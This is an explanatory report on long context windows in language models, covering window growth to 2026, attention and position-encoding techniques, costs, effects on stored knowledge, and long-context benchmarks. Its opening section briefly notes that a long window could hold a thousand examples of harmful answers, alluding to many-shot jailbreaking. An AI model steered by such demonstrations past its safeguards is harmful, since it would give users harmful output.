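# Longer context windows and many-shot in-context learning as changes in what AI models can do

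## What is a context window, and how long have context windows become?

A context window is the largest amount of text that a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can take into account at once. This includes both the text the model is given and the text it writes in reply. In 2020 a leading model's window held about three pages. At the end of 2026 the leading models have windows of about 1,500 pages. A model can pick up a task from text in its window without further training, so a longer window may change what an existing model can do, for better or worse. For example, someone could use a long window to show a model a thousand correctly sorted invoices or a thousand examples of a model giving harmful answers.

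### Tokens, weights and the window

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A common word such as "cat" is one token, while a long word breaks into several. Google's developer documentation page *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. Three quarters of a word per token is a useful average for English. The same content takes more tokens in many other languages, so a context window of the same size holds less of it.

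The prompt is the text that goes into the model. In a chat application, it includes the developer's standing instructions, any attached files, the results of any web search, and the conversation so far, along with the user's latest question. From this text, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

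A model's answer takes up room in the context window, just as the question does, because each new token becomes part of the text on which the next one depends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and at most 128,000 output. Reasoning models also need room for the intermediate reasoning they write out before they answer. In Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the input, the reasoning and the answer all share one window, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*.

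A model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. During training, a developer runs the model on a vast amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and nothing a user types changes them.

A model can therefore draw only on what is in its weights or its window. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of 18 May, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. Its weights hold nothing about an event in September, so the model can discuss that event only if a user pastes in an article about it or a search tool fetches one. A company's internal files, or a remark the user made an hour ago, must also be in the window for the model to use them. Products that seem to remember a user from one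 week to the next do so by saving notes and putting them back into the prompt. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop the oldest part, replace it with a summary, or stop.

### Learning from the prompt

Suppose that a prompt contains three lines in a made-up word code:

- lamp → amplka
- stone → toneska
- bird → irdbka

After three example lines of a code, a prompt ends with an incomplete fourth line, "cloud →". The code moves the first letter to the end and adds "ka", so the correct continuation is "loudcka". Training cannot have put this particular code into the model's weights. It gave the model a general ability to continue patterns, and the three examples supply the specific code. Improvement at a task that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The improvement disappears if the user deletes the examples.

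Each worked example is called a demonstration, or "shot". Few-shot prompting uses a handful of them, and many-shot prompting uses hundreds or thousands. A handful leaves many cases unclear. For example, the three lines above don't show how the code treats hyphenated names or words that begin with a vowel, but a list of a thousand words probably would.

For years, the size of the context window kept the number of demonstrations in a prompt small. Suppose a model has to sort customer complaints by department, and each complaint with its correct label takes 500 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens, enough for three demonstrations and the new complaint. A window of 4,000 tokens has room for seven demonstrations, and a window of a million has room for nearly two thousand, the size of a small training set.

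With two thousand labelled complaints, a developer could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. The result lasts and uses no room in the context window, but fine-tuning requires a training run and either access to the weights or a service from the company that holds them. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra, as TrustList notes, so customers can only teach that model a task through the prompt.

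Retrieval lets a model with a window of a few thousand tokens answer questions about an archive of any size. The documents stay in a store outside the model, a search program selects the passages that look relevant to a question, and only those go into the prompt. This works only if the search finds the right passages. Subquadratic argues in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) that selecting, summarising or discarding text in advance risks losing something before it is clear whether the task needs it. Subquadratic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a model with a very long window, but the argument is sound for some questions, such as how a witness's story shifted over three weeks of a trial, which no single passage of the transcript can answer. For a question about one clause in one contract, a good search may work just as well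 as a long window, and it gives the model far less text to process.

### From 2,000 tokens to a million

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a typical context window at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the size of a long essay, while a million tokens is the size of several long novels. At three quarters of a word per token, 4,000 tokens are about 3,000 English words, and a million are about 750,000, or five novels of 150,000 words each. Simons (2026) reports in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* that Google tells its subscribers a million tokens cover up to 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code. The table gives the main steps in the growth of context windows, with word counts calculated at the same rate.

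| Date | Model and developer | Context window (tokens) | English words, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | about 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Early 2023 | Typical models | about 4,000 | 3,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1,000,000, later 2,000,000 | 750,000, later 1.5 million |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000, at first in beta | 750,000 |
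| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,048,576 | 790,000 |
| October 2026 | Fern (Mirendil) | 10,000,000 | 7.5 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 | 790,000 |
| December 2026 | Savant (Subquadratic) | 4,000,000 | 3 million |

Most of the growth in context windows came between early 2023, when a typical window held 4,000 tokens, and February 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million. Since then, the leading laboratories' longest windows have stayed close to a million. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 survey, tracks how each company's windows have changed. Google raised Gemini 1.5 Pro to two million tokens, then returned to one million for later models.

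The other two laboratories took longer to reach a million tokens. Anthropic kept its models at 200,000 tokens from March 2024, opened a million to a limited group of customers with Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, and made it generally available on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. OpenAI offered a million on GPT-4.1, but only to developers, and then gave GPT-5.2 a smaller window. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reports that window as 400,000 tokens, while the survey lists it as 256,000, with 400,000 in some configurations. OpenAI returned to a million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The largest windows have hardly grown since 2024, but most users of Claude and ChatGPT first got one of that size in 2026.

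The current models have context windows of nearly the same size, about a million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a million tokens for Anthropic's model, or about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the same figure for an earlier version. In Google's Gemini 4 family, Carbon has 1,048,576 tokens (2²⁰), according to AI Toolbox's *Gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026), as does Argon, according to 杨. Neon, the mid-tier model that Google released in November, has a million, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026).

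Some smaller developers offer even longer context windows. Subquadratic's Savant, introduced on 2 December 2026, takes four million tokens, and Mirendil's Fern takes ten million. A model with a longer window is not necessarily more capable in general, however. In Subquadratic's own comparison, Savant scores 66.4% on a test of software engineering, against 71.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

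The leading laboratories could probably have offered longer windows. Google did for a time, and the March 2026 survey describes Claude 3 as technically capable of a million tokens in 2024, two years before Anthropic made that length generally available. In a September 2025 engineering article quoted in the survey, Anthropic argued that irrelevant material would remain a problem for windows of every size and that the remedy was "better management of existing capacity". Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since its windows were mostly shorter than Google's, but it gave its largest model a million tokens within six months. None of the three laboratories has since moved its leading model far beyond that length. Cost is probably part of the reason, because each token requires more computation as the text grows longer, unless the developer changes the model's design.

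### What fits, what a model can use, and what it can then do

A model's specifications state how much text fits in its context window, but the advertised number can mislead. The limit depends on the model and on its inference configuration, the settings under which a company runs a trained model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard window of 200,000 tokens in February 2026 and a million in March, under the same name and version number. An application may also handle less text than its model's window suggests. Subscribers to Google's paid plans have complained that the Gemini chat application loses track of a conversation long before it reaches a million tokens, and Simons describes a stark discrepancy between the model's window and the chat's. A request may also reach other limits before it fills the window. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* sets a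 maximum of 600 images or PDF pages per request, so a PDF of a thousand pages is too long even if its text is well under a million tokens.

How much of that text a model can use well has to be tested. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* explains that models tend to perform worse as the input grows, an effect researchers call "context rot". The effective context length, up to which a model still performs a given task well, is often shorter than the window. It varies with the task, because finding one sentence in a long document is much easier than comparing every chapter with every other. Models with the same window can also differ widely. In *Long Context Benchmarks*, the best million-token model of March 2026 scored about three times as high as another on the same retrieval test, though under different test settings. Newer models can also handle long inputs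 better without having a longer window. Google's *Gemini 2.5 report* records better performance than Gemini 1.5 Pro on inputs of up to a million tokens, a length the older model already accepted.

It is harder to establish what a longer window lets a model do, because a task may not depend on the window as it seems to. According to 杨, Google's engineers used Gemini 4 Argon to restructure tens of millions of lines of code in the Chrome browser. By Google's own conversion, that is hundreds of times more code than the window holds, so the model must have worked on it in portions. Success on a huge body of material is therefore weak evidence that a huge window was necessary. Similarly, a model that can find any line in a grammar book may not translate well with the book's help. To show that the window gives a model a new ability, an experimenter has to test the same model on the same task with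 and without the long material, and preferably also with a search program that supplies only the relevant passages.

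## How is a context window made longer, and what does that cost?

Processing a longer text takes more computation and memory, and the model must also handle positions beyond any in its training. These difficulties all come from attention, the operation through which a language model combines information from different tokens. Developers have several ways around them, only some of which change the model's weights. This difference matters for whether a model with a longer window is still the same model.

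### What attention does and what it costs

In the sentence "The supplier sent the invoice late, so we paid it in June", a model needs information from "invoice" to process "it". In attention, the model calculates three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To score each token so far, the model multiplies the query for "it" by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. If "invoice" has a share of 0.7, most of the information in the mix comes from "invoice". A large model repeats this in dozens of successive layers, each with several sets of queries, called heads, that work in parallel.

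Attention computes a score for each token with itself and with every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 scores per head. That is about 8 million scores for 4,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, or 62,500 times as many scores for a text 250 times as long. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work of attention, as Dotson (2026) explains in a SiliconANGLE article on Subquadratic's Savant model.

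The model's computation outside attention handles each token separately, so it grows only in proportion to length, and it makes up most of the total for short texts. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained a small model several times on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Their training times show where attention becomes the larger share. Training took 27.9 hours of processor time with pieces of 512 tokens, 33.6 hours (a fifth more) with pieces of 4,096 tokens, and 83.4 hours with pieces of 32,768 tokens.

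Memory is the other cost. Each new token of an answer needs the keys and values of everything before it. Recalculating them at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights that anyone can download, each token takes up

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

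or about 131 kilobytes. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value, "dimensions" are the numbers in each list, and each number takes two bytes. A million tokens would therefore need about 131 gigabytes. The model's own weights take up about 16 gigabytes at the same precision, and the Nvidia processors that Uzunoglu and colleagues used have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A single user with a million-token prompt would need two of those processors for the cache alone.

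Llama 3.1 8B already saves memory through grouped-query attention, in which each layer's 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. Without it, the cache for a million tokens would be four times as large, about 524 gigabytes. A large cache also makes generating text slower, because the processor has to read the cache again for every new token.

### Why a model fails at positions it has never seen

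More processors can solve the memory problem, but they don't help a model trained only on short texts. Attention as described so far ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same scores. Most current models add the order through rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* explains (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

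RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position m, pair number j turns by m × θⱼ, where

θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

and d is the number of dimensions. A pair (x, y) becomes (x cos mθⱼ − y sin mθⱼ, x sin mθⱼ + y cos mθⱼ). The contribution of a pair to the attention score depends on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, turning both arrows changes the angle between them by (m − n)θⱼ. The score therefore reflects how far apart the two tokens are, wherever they stand in the text. A word three tokens back has the same relation to the current one on page 1 as on page 200.

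With 128 dimensions there are 64 pairs, which turn at very different speeds. The fastest turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token and completes a circle in about six tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens. If a developer trains such a model on texts of 4,096 tokens, the fastest pair completes about 650 circles over the length of a text, while the slowest turns by only 27 degrees. By the formula, 46 of the pairs complete at least one circle in training and the other 18 never do.

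If someone then gives the model a text of 32,768 tokens, the slowest pair turns by as much as 217 degrees. Angles that large never occurred in training, so the attention scores become unreliable and the model's predictions get worse, often sharply. The fast pairs don't have this problem, because they went through every angle during training. But they repeat every few tokens, so they can't distinguish a word 10 tokens back from one 10,000 tokens back. Liu and colleagues see a contradiction in this design, because only the slow pairs can register long distances, yet those pairs fail beyond the training length.

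### Rescaling the positions

Position interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, squeezes a long text into the range of positions that training covered. If L is the old length and L′ the new one, a token at position m gets the position

m × L/L′

instead. To go from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the software divides every position by eight. Token 8,000 gets position 1,000, token 8,001 gets position 1,000.125, and the last token gets position 4,096. No pair now turns further than it did in training.

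The drawback is that neighbouring tokens move closer together. The fastest pair now turns by about 7 degrees from one token to the next, down from 57, so the model has to detect word order from much smaller differences. Developers therefore usually train the model briefly after the change. Liu and colleagues criticise the method for treating all the pairs alike when only the slow ones had a problem.

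YaRN, a method that Bowen Peng and colleagues published later in 2023, treats the pairs differently according to their speed. It leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, which preserves the order of nearby words. It slows the slowest pairs by the full factor, eight in this example, so that they stay within the 27 degrees they covered in training. It slows the pairs in between by intermediate amounts. With YaRN, training on texts of 64,000 tokens was enough for a window of 128,000. Liu and colleagues name Llama 3.1 among the models that adopted it. LongRoPE, a later method, searches by computer for the best factor for each pair. It reached a window of two million tokens after training on texts of 256,000.

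A developer can also increase the base, which is the number 10,000 in the formula. This slows down all the pairs except the fastest, and it slows the slowest ones most. A formula in the survey gives the smallest base that supports a given length. For a model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens that has to handle 32,768, that base is about 150,000.

A much smaller base also prevents unfamiliar angles, because every pair then completes its circle during training. The model still predicts the next word fluently in long texts, but it has lost the slow pairs and does badly at tasks that depend on distant material. A model that writes smoothly after 100,000 tokens may be using only the last few thousand. Liu and colleagues call fluent prediction in long texts weak extrapolation, and success at tasks that depend on distant material strong extrapolation.

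### Training on long documents

Developers usually get strong extrapolation by combining rescaling with continued training on long texts. They first train the model on short pieces of text, where attention takes little compute. Then they rescale the positions or raise the base and continue training on books, code repositories and other long documents, sometimes in several stages of increasing length. According to research that Uzunoglu and colleagues cite, this produces long-context ability more efficiently than training at the full length from the start.

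These techniques spread quickly. Liu and colleagues report that the context windows of openly available models grew from 2,000 tokens in April 2023 to two million in February 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached one million that same month.

Text suitable for long-context training is scarce because few documents run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers can't simply fill the window with short documents. In a chain of unrelated news articles, for example, nothing in the first article helps to predict the last, so training on the chain doesn't teach the model to use distant text. Much of the research in this area has therefore gone into selecting or constructing long documents.

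### Sparse attention

Rescaling and further training don't reduce the computation that attention requires, because the model still calculates a score between each token and every earlier one. This standard method is called dense attention. In sparse attention, the model calculates scores for only some of the earlier tokens. A simple version keeps the most recent few thousand tokens and a handful from the very beginning. This takes little computation, but the model can't attend to the middle of a long document.

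Subquadratic's Savant model, which has a window of four million tokens, uses a version that selects tokens by their content, so a token can still draw on any part of the text. The company reports that the computation for both selecting and attending grows only in proportion to length. By its own figures, Savant's attention layers need 23 times less computation than dense ones to read a prompt of 128,000 tokens, and 575 times less at four million. The company also reports that Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin answering a prompt of one million tokens and 45 seconds for one of four million.

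The company's figures are at least consistent with its description. Processing four times as much text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas the work of dense attention would grow sixteenfold. But the factor of 575 applies only to the attention layers. The other layers do as much work as before, so the saving for the whole model must be smaller. Sparse attention of this kind probably doesn't solve the memory problem either, because the software has to keep the keys and values of every token if any of them may become relevant.

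The method also carries some of the risk that Subquadratic sees in retrieval, because its attention layers skip most of the text and could miss the right passage. However, they make a new selection for each token and each layer, which gives them many more chances to find it. Testing is needed to measure how often they miss it.

Subquadratic could apparently offer a window longer than four million tokens. Dotson reports that it launched in May 2026 with a model that had a 12-million-token window. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, said the company chose a smaller window for Savant to give customers time to get used to it. He also said the businesses it works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million.

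### Three routes to a longer window

A company can lengthen a model's context window without changing the model, by raising the limit it sets for customers. It may train a model to handle a million tokens but at first offer only 200,000, perhaps because it lacks the memory to serve longer prompts to everyone. Claude Opus 4.6's window probably grew this way in early 2026, although the model's unchanged name doesn't prove that its weights were unchanged.

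Users of an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, can extend the window themselves. They leave the weights unchanged but edit the position-encoding settings, for example by applying YaRN's factors or a larger base, and run the model on longer texts than its developer intended. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that need no training, including some that cap the distance between tokens at the largest value seen in training. The results are usually worse than with further training, but the change takes minutes and doesn't require the developer's permission. Customers of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI can't do this with the companies' leading models because they can't access the position settings.

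Only the third route, further training by a developer, changes the weights. It generally gives the best long-context performance, but it produces a different model, which may also respond differently to short prompts. Microsoft's Phi-3 came in versions with windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The longer version had gone through additional training, so the two differ in their weights as well as their window lengths. Whether an extension changes the weights will matter for rules on when a developer must test a model again.

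### What a model may lose when it trains on longer text

In an August 2026 paper, Uzunoglu and colleagues gave ordinary short test questions to the short-window and long-window versions of Phi-3 and of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The long-window versions tended to score lower, although they had trained on more text. But on one set of reasoning problems, the gap between the smaller Phi-3 models could have been due to chance when the prompt included a few examples.

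Their explanation is that training on longer text teaches a model to rely more on its window and less on its weights. Suppose a book in the training data names Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, and fifty pages later contains the words "The capital of Burkina Faso is". A model with a short window can only get the next word right by having learned the fact, but a model with a long window can copy the name from the earlier page, so training does less to store the fact in its weights.

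To test this, they trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters (weights). They used seven training windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens, each twice the last. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens, in four passes through a collection of long books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Models of the same size started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps, so only the window length differed. The researchers then tested the models on short inputs, with no supporting documents.

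Performance first rose with the training window and then fell. It peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and at about 8,192 tokens on predicting the next word in ordinary text. The pattern was the same at all four sizes and with two other forms of position encoding.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the two smaller models again on windows of the same lengths, but filled them with shuffled 512-token pieces from different books. Performance on next-word prediction stayed almost level from the shortest window to the longest. If long windows were just harder to train on, it should have fallen here too. Both the gain and the later loss evidently depended on useful information in the distant text.

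They also fine-tuned larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the question's subject. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test supplied documents supporting the right answer, but they did worse when it supplied none and were easier to mislead with documents supporting a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction". Even when eight irrelevant documents came before the question, models trained with relevant documents were 3.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate than models trained with only irrelevant ones, which had seen that format in training.

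A further experiment suggests where in the model the change occurs. Fine-tuning only the attention layers made the models better at using supporting documents but also easier to mislead. Fine-tuning only the other main layers, the feed-forward networks, where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge, made the models better at working without documents.

The effect doesn't appear for every task, though. In tests with tiny models on artificial puzzles, training with more worked examples made the models more dependent on examples for operations on strings of bits and letters, but made no difference for one kind of digit arithmetic. The researchers suggest that models come to depend on examples when learning to follow them is easier than learning the rule.

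They support the argument with a short proof. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for a model with a window of k tokens to keep its expected error below a fixed level. For any longer window m, I(m) ≤ I(k), because a model with the longer window can ignore the extra text and do what the shorter-window model does. A model with more context therefore needs no more task information in its weights, and may need less. The proof does not show whether training actually produces models that store less, so the experiments have to test that.

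The experiments are small. The largest model trained from scratch had less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small model by current standards, and the longest window was about 33,000 tokens. The fine-tuning runs used larger models but cut off each example at 1,024 tokens, so they test the relevance of the context rather than its length. Across five test sets, the best training window was between 15 and 32 times the average length of a test item, which suggests that longer test items would favour longer windows. Uzunoglu and colleagues name larger models and more data as the next step.

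These experiments also used one length throughout training, whereas developers of large models usually do most of the training on shorter pieces of text and extend the window towards the end, when the weights already hold a great deal of knowledge. That may avoid most of the loss. The Phi-3 and OLMo 3 comparisons suggest that some of it remains, but they are weaker evidence, because any further training can make a model forget some of what it knew. So it is plausible, but unproven, that million-token models lose some stored knowledge in exchange for better use of the prompt. Users who put the right documents in the prompt may not notice such a loss.

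### The price of reading a full window

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens in November 2026, so a full window of input costs $8, before any output. The price per token is the same for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one, although attention takes more computation per token in the longer prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 per million for longer ones. A 150,000-token prompt therefore costs 7.5 cents, compared with one cent for 100,000 tokens.

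OpenAI also charges more for long prompts. The basic price of GPT-6.2 Astra is $8 per million tokens, the same as for Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). According to TrustList, the price doubles for the whole request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, so the largest permitted input, 922,000 tokens, costs $14.75.

Caching makes it much cheaper to read the same text again. The provider stores the keys and values from the first request and loads them for the next one, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the text. This works only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. Developers therefore put the long document first and the new question last. The table shows the cost of reading the largest possible input at the listed rates, excluding the price of the answer.

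| Model | Largest input (tokens) | Reading without a cache | Reading and storing | Each rereading from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8.00 | $10.00 for 5 minutes, $16.00 for an hour | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 922,000 | $14.75 | $18.44 for 30 minutes, $36.88 for 12 hours | $0.74 |

The price of rereading a cached prompt has fallen faster than the price of reading it the first time. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for long prompts and $2 per million for cached ones, so the same 922,000 tokens cost $18.44 to read and $1.84 to reread. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper for the first reading and 60% cheaper for each rereading.

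Caching lowers the price of rereading a prompt, which makes it practical to teach a model through its prompt. Suppose a company fills the window of Fable 5.2 with nearly two thousand labelled customer complaints and uses them to sort a thousand new ones, one per request. Without caching, the model reads a million tokens for each new complaint, and the company pays about $8,000 in total. If it sends the requests in quick succession and reuses the cache, it pays a little over $200.

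## How much of a long context can a model use?

A model accepts a million tokens if it can process a prompt of that length and return an answer. To use them, it has to find the relevant information anywhere in the prompt and work with it correctly. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), which introduces Stanford University's public comparison of models, notes that support for long inputs "does not equate to strong long context capabilities". It adds that earlier long-context models failed even at relatively simple tasks, such as finding one planted sentence.

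How much of a long context a model can use depends on the task. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The model scored 76% at picking out one of eight similar passages and 72% at finding every direct link to a point in a network. It scored only 39% at following links through a network for several steps.

### From one planted fact to eight similar ones

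In the simplest test, called "needle in a haystack", the tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about other things and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In one version, the needle is a remark that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write weekly, and the tester asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The question and the needle share most of their important words, so a model can succeed by matching words. Leading models have scored almost perfectly on such tests since at least 2025.

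RULER is a set of 13 tasks in four categories, which Mai and Attia list as retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregation (such as finding the most common words in a text) and question answering. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% and GPT-4 81.2%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. Subquadratic reports 92.6% for its Savant model at four million tokens.

By late October 2026, Mirendil had also run RULER on Fern, its model with a ten-million-token context window, but only as a basic check. The company planned to publish full long-context results later, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026).

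MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. Google researchers proposed it in 2024, and OpenAI published the version that companies now use, MRCR v2. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical.

A small test item might contain five requests, each followed by the finished text: a poem about rain, a letter about rain, a second poem about rain, a poem about snow, and a third poem about rain. The final instruction is to reproduce the second poem about rain, which is the text that followed the third request. A search for "poem about rain" finds three equally good matches, and nothing in the second poem marks it as the second. The model has to exclude the letter and the snow poem, put the remaining three in order, and copy the second.

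The hardest version has eight identical requests, or needles, spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model that found all eight texts but chose among them at random would pick the right one 12.5% of the time. The score is the average match between the model's text and the correct text, so a partly correct copy earns partial credit, and a score of 76% doesn't mean the model answered 76% of the items perfectly.

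In Anthropic's results, the "1M" score is an average over prompts of 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, the upper half of the window. A few of these prompts were too long for Anthropic's customers to send, but leaving them out changed the score by less than one percentage point.

### Matching by meaning and following links

NoLiMa, a needle test that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes the words that the question and the needle share. *Context Rot*, a 2025 study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber at the retrieval-software company Chroma, gives an example in which the question is which character has been to Helsinki and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The needle doesn't mention Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is there and use that fact to find the needle among thousands of irrelevant sentences. Hong and colleagues count 72.4% of NoLiMa's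 question-and-needle pairs as needing such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer may come from a missing fact or a failed search.

GraphWalks fills the prompt with a network. Each line records a link from one point to another, and the points are named with random strings of digits and letters. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. In the easier task, "parents", the model has to list every point that links to a given one. For E, the answer is C. In the harder task, breadth-first search (BFS), it has to list every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. Two steps from A, the answer is D and E. A model that overlooks the link A→C also misses E, because the only path from A to E goes through C.

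The GraphWalks score, called F1, combines precision (the share of listed points that are correct) with recall (the share of correct points that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model answers D, E and F, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 score is 0.8.

Anthropic found several faults in the published test. For many questions the correct answer was an empty list, but the scoring rule gave that answer zero. The BFS instructions were also unclear about whether to list only the points exactly N steps away or all points within N steps. Anthropic corrected both, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with results from the original version.

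Hong and colleagues note that a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, which is harder to search. A lower score at a million tokens may therefore reflect a harder question as well as a longer text.

Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), a newer test, similarly requires models to keep track of facts that change over the course of a document. If a mystery novel mentions that John gave Mary the knife, a reader needs to know that Mary has it when the murder happens in the next chapter. Some problems require only the latest update, while others are harder.

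### Questions about real documents

AA-LCR, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of questions whose answers depend on several real documents, such as company reports and legal texts. The documents for each question total about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of a leading model's window. In Subquadratic's comparison, Savant scored 84.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 82.2%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81.8% and Google's Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. Several of these are small, cheap models, so careful reading at this length no longer requires the most capable model.

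LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code. Each has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Human experts, with 15 minutes for each question, answered 53.7% correctly. That is a low bar, because nobody can read a long book in 15 minutes. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.0%, GPT-4o 46.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.3%. Subquadratic reports 68% for Savant.

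These tests resemble office work more than a list of random links does, but their results are harder to interpret. A model may answer correctly because a public document was in its training data or because it picked the right option by chance. If it fails, the tester can't easily tell whether it missed a passage or misinterpreted it.

### Scores from 2025 to autumn 2026

Eight-needle MRCR v2 gives the clearest record of change, because several companies have reported scores for it near a million tokens.

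| Model | Date | Score in the longest range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24.5% | Anthropic, from an outside tester |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 76.0% to 78.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks*, from OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | OpenAI |

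Within a year, the best score rose from not far above random choice to nearly perfect. The three Claude and Gemini models in the table and GPT-5.4 all accepted a million tokens in some form, so window size can't explain the differences in their scores. On prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long context.

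Small differences in the table mean little. *Long Context Benchmarks* found scores of 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9% for GPT-5.2 on this test at up to 256,000 tokens, from testers who used different reasoning settings and ways of averaging. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are the model's best scores at any level of reasoning effort, from a research environment that may differ from the product. These differences in method could not explain the rise from 18.5% to 96.3%. It is less clear how far the gain carries over to other tasks, since a developer can easily generate practice conversations like those in MRCR and train a model on them.

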